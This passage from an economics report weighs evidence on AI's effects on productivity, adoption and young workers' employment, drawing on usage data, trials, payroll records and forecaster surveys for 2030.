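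Usage also became more concentrated as models improved, contrary to any forecast that it would spread evenly across tasks exposed to AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) sorted Claude conversations from November 2025 into more than 3,000 work tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, up from 21% in January 2025, and fixing software errors alone accounted for 6%. Among businesses that connect their own programs to Claude, the top ten tasks' share of use rose from 28% to 32% in three months.

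These percentages are shares of AI use, not of all work. Correcting software could be 6% of conversations whether Claude does 1% or half of all such corrections. To test an exposure forecast properly, researchers would also need to know how often people do each task without AI.

### Adoption by firms and by task

Surveys of firms give very different figures for AI adoption. A Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, carried out between February and April 2026, found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, rising to 83% of those with at least 1,000 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). In the United States, a Census Bureau survey in late 2025 found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when larger firms were given more weight. The American survey took place earlier and includes very small firms, so the gap doesn't show that French firms are far ahead.

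A growth model needs the share of task instances done with AI, which neither figure measures. A law firm counts as a user whether it uses AI for one contract or for all of them. The 10% that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 is therefore partly a judgement. The French survey distinguishes experimental, limited and intensive use, which is closer to what modellers need.

Where people live also affects how quickly use spreads. Appel and colleagues found that Claude use per person was becoming more equal across US states. If that rate continued, use would be equal in two to five years, compared with around half a century for earlier technologies. However, they based this estimate on only three months of change, and they found no sign of similar convergence between countries.

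### Productivity trials

METR ran a trial of AI's effect on experienced programmers in early 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%, so a survey of them would have shown a speedup when AI had slowed them down.

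METR began a follow-up later in 2025. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% of the total time. But the trial measures no saving if the developer leaves out those three tasks. It also gets harder to find people willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

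Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced agents improved most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Converting all these results to output per hour makes them easier to compare with the scenarios.

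| Evidence or assumption | Change in output per hour on the work studied |
|---|---|
| METR's first trial | −16% |
| METR's follow-up, new recruits | +4% |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | +22% |
| Customer support agents | +15% |
| Modest scenario, mid-2026 | +35% |
| Substantial scenario, mid-2026 | +42% |
| Extreme scenario, mid-2026 | +57% |
| Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations | about +400% |

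These trials all found smaller gains than those in even the modest scenario. However, they tested much weaker models than those of late 2026, and the customer support figure averages over all the agents' work, including problems where they ignored the AI. The estimate from Claude conversations likely overstates the gains, because people choose to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and a conversation doesn't record how long they later spend checking the result. Korinek and colleagues cite other trials and results from leading firms for their starting values, which are about a quarter of the conversation-based estimate on a logarithmic scale.

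Productivity gains on individual tasks may also not make the whole firm more productive. Only 31% of the French firms that used generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains, equal to about a fifth of all firms in the survey's scope. Fuller says that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, partly because companies don't train their staff to use AI.

### The employment gap for young workers

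The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from US payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers. They divided occupations into five groups by their Eloundou ratings. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap.

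The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't quit or lose their jobs more often than before. A small drop in hiring can have a large effect over time. If a firm loses 3% of its young staff each month but hires only enough to replace 2.8%, it will have about 8% fewer of them after 43 months, even if it fires no one.

A gap this large for young workers can also occur with little change in national statistics. About 57% of 22- to 25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed groups, but that age group made up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample. An 11% fall in their employment in those groups therefore removed less than 0.57 × 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

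Several findings suggest that AI is a cause. Employment of young workers fell most where people used Claude to automate tasks, with no similar pattern where they used it mainly as an assistant. Excluding technology firms or allowing for interest rates and remote work made little difference. The gap also kept widening after it had cancelled out the pandemic boom in exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't treat the 19% as a causal estimate. The gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 18 percentage points, but it halved to 9 when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. The adjustment may remove the effect of a separate problem in the graduate job market, or it may remove part of AI's effect, since AI may be best at replacing the knowledge taught in formal education. The gap also depends on the sample. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13.2 points in the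 ADP data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, with a margin of error that included zero.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found a similar decline for young workers in Denmark but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. This raises another doubt about whether AI caused the decline directly, since firms that use it should then have cut hiring more. The test isn't decisive, because firms that adopt AI may be growing for other reasons, and firms that haven't adopted it may stop hiring in anticipation.

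### Evidence from France and Canada

The French evidence is less precise. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time has passed. The first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, although some firms blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons. The paper also reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. This fits the US pattern but is weak evidence about AI by itself, because young people also find less work when firms cut hiring for other reasons.

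Statistics Canada looked at hiring rates instead of the number of young people in work. It used labour force surveys to compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that hiring of 15- to 29-year-olds fell in jobs with high exposure to AI, and fell more in jobs with low exposure.

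| Country and age group | Outcome | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Number employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The age groups could explain part of the difference between the two countries. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth job market since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. If teenagers mostly look for work in shops and restaurants, their difficulty finding work would reduce hiring in jobs less exposed to AI and hide an AI effect on recent graduates. Tahsin Mehdi of Statistics Canada also mentions US tariffs and changes in immigration as competing explanations.

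Mehdi's caution about starting dates also applies to the US figures. Hiring in Canadian jobs that involve a lot of coding was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and later fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between the two periods. The later fall could be an effect of AI, but firms may also have been correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Even within one country, findings can depend on which outcome is measured. Research by the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had come to have more trouble finding work relative to those in less exposed ones, while job losses were similar in both kinds of occupation. This is closer to the US result than to Statistics Canada's, but the comparison begins in 2019, before generative AI could have had much effect.

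None of the studies finds mass layoffs across the economy or a large fall in total employment, but they disagree about whether AI has reduced entry-level hiring. A forecast of "job losses from AI" can be scored against them only if it specifies the age group, the occupations, and whether it refers to hiring, layoffs or the number of people employed.

### Telling a modest future from an extreme one

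Weak effects on employment so far don't rule out large ones later. Korinek and colleagues write that the data fit both a future in which AI's effects stay small and the very beginning of an extreme one. Almost all the differences between their scenarios appear after 2027. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that labour-market effects to date have "very little predictive power" for effects five or more years ahead.

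Forecasters can learn more from the causes of those effects than from employment itself. In the model, reach and use follow S-shaped curves from their mid-2026 values to their 2030 values, and the gain per task rises steadily. Following these paths for a year gives predictions for mid-2027. The last row is the share of work done with AI multiplied by the logarithmic gain and by labour's 60% share of income.

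| | Mid-2026 | Modest, mid-2027 | Substantial, mid-2027 | Extreme, mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 10% | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Extra output per hour on that work | 35%, 42% or 57% | 35% | 46% | 73% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50%, 75% or 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
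| Total gain in TFP | 0.3–0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the least useful early signal. In mid-2026 the scenarios differ by only about 0.1% of output. Over the next year, AI adds about 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth in the modest scenario and 1.1 points in the extreme one. Even the larger increase would be hard to attribute to AI from one year's data, because business cycles and data revisions can change measured TFP growth by similar amounts.

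Diffusion is more informative, as long as it is measured the same way each time. In the scenarios, people use AI for between 12% and 19% of the relevant instances in mid-2027. That seven-point range is much smaller than the gap between the French and American adoption surveys, so switching surveys could make modest adoption look extreme. Repeating the same survey of what share of a task people did with AI last week would be more useful than counting the firms that use it.

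The gain per task and the automation share are even more promising, because the scenarios already differ on both in mid-2026 and forecasters can compare them with data before 2027. New trials with current models could show whether the gain is closer to 35% or 57%, provided they count time spent checking and include tasks people don't want to do without AI.

Forecasters should track automation separately in chat and business use, because the combined share can rise even if nobody changes how they use either product. About half of the use of Claude's chat product looks like automation, compared with about three-quarters of the use by businesses through their own programs. If business use grew from half to 80% of the total, with these rates unchanged, the combined share would rise from 62.5% to 70%.

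Short-term trends in this share can also mislead. Appel and colleagues found that conversations in which people simply handed Claude a task rose from 27% of chat use in January 2025 to 39% in August. Extending that trend would have given about 44% in November, but the share fell to 32%. New features may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely, so the fall didn't necessarily mean Claude had become less able to work alone.

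The combination of signals matters more than any one of them. If employment has barely changed, people already use AI for most of the tasks it can do, and each use saves little time, then AI's future effects are more likely to be modest unless the technology improves. If employment has barely changed but few people use an AI that saves a great deal of time and needs little supervision, the effects may be delayed, and wider use alone could bring large changes.

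Young workers' employment is hard to use in this test because the model makes no separate prediction for 22-year-olds. The 19% gap could be an early sign of wider job losses, or a lasting change in recruitment that never affects experienced staff. A decline among workers in their thirties in the same occupations would suggest wider job losses. By June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found no comparable gap at those ages.

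### What forecasters expect for 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy, first without any set scenario and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

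Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. AI specialists gave a combined 62% to moderate and rapid progress, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

Most economists thus expected large advances in AI, yet their forecasts for the economy stayed close to past trends.

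| Median economist's forecast | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| TFP growth per year, five-year average | 1.0% | 1.2% | about 2% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% |

Under rapid progress, AI specialists and superforecasters both expected growth of 3.7%, slightly more than economists did. The groups differed more about the late 2040s, for which economists forecast growth of 3.5% in that scenario, superforecasters 4.0% and AI specialists 5.3%. Economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 59.2% under slow progress. Karger and colleagues treat the difference, roughly 10 million workers, as an effect of AI.

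These forecasts are cautious compared with the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In their substantial scenario, GDP grows by an average of about 3.4% a year from 2024 to 2030, and in the extreme one by about 6.9%. The economists forecast 3.3% under rapid progress, which is close to the substantial scenario, even though they were asked to imagine more capable AI, including robots that can work in any home or factory. Their most common reason was that technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

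Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they held different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. In the growth formula, most of the gap between forecasts came from exposure and use. The two results are compatible because slow diffusion counts in the survey as a belief about the economy, not about AI. Better benchmark forecasts alone would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

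The survey can't validate any economic model yet, since it records what people expected. Its forecasts will also be hard to score, because the economists' typical 80% range for growth under rapid progress ran from 1.2% to 5.5%. Average growth of 2.5% would fall well within that range but also exactly match their overall forecast. Labour force participation may be a better test than unemployment, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6% in 2030 even under rapid progress.

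At most one of the three sets of conditional forecasts can be tested directly, because only one scenario can be the best match for 2030. Choosing that scenario may be difficult because each one combines research, creative work, business and robotics, and AI could match the rapid scenario in mathematics and the slow one in housework. The survey told respondents to pick the closest overall match, so two people could agree about every ability and still choose different scenarios. Asking for forecasts conditional on separate abilities would avoid this, but it would lengthen a survey that already took eight hours on average.

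The forecasts for individual occupations offer a cleaner comparison. Economists forecast whether employment in different groups of occupations would grow or shrink between 2025 and 2030. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these forecasts and the 2023 Eloundou exposure ratings. Most economists expected job losses in many blue-collar occupations but were more optimistic about white-collar ones. If office jobs shrink relative to manual ones by 2030, the exposure ratings will have been a better guide to which jobs were at risk than the economists' forecasts.
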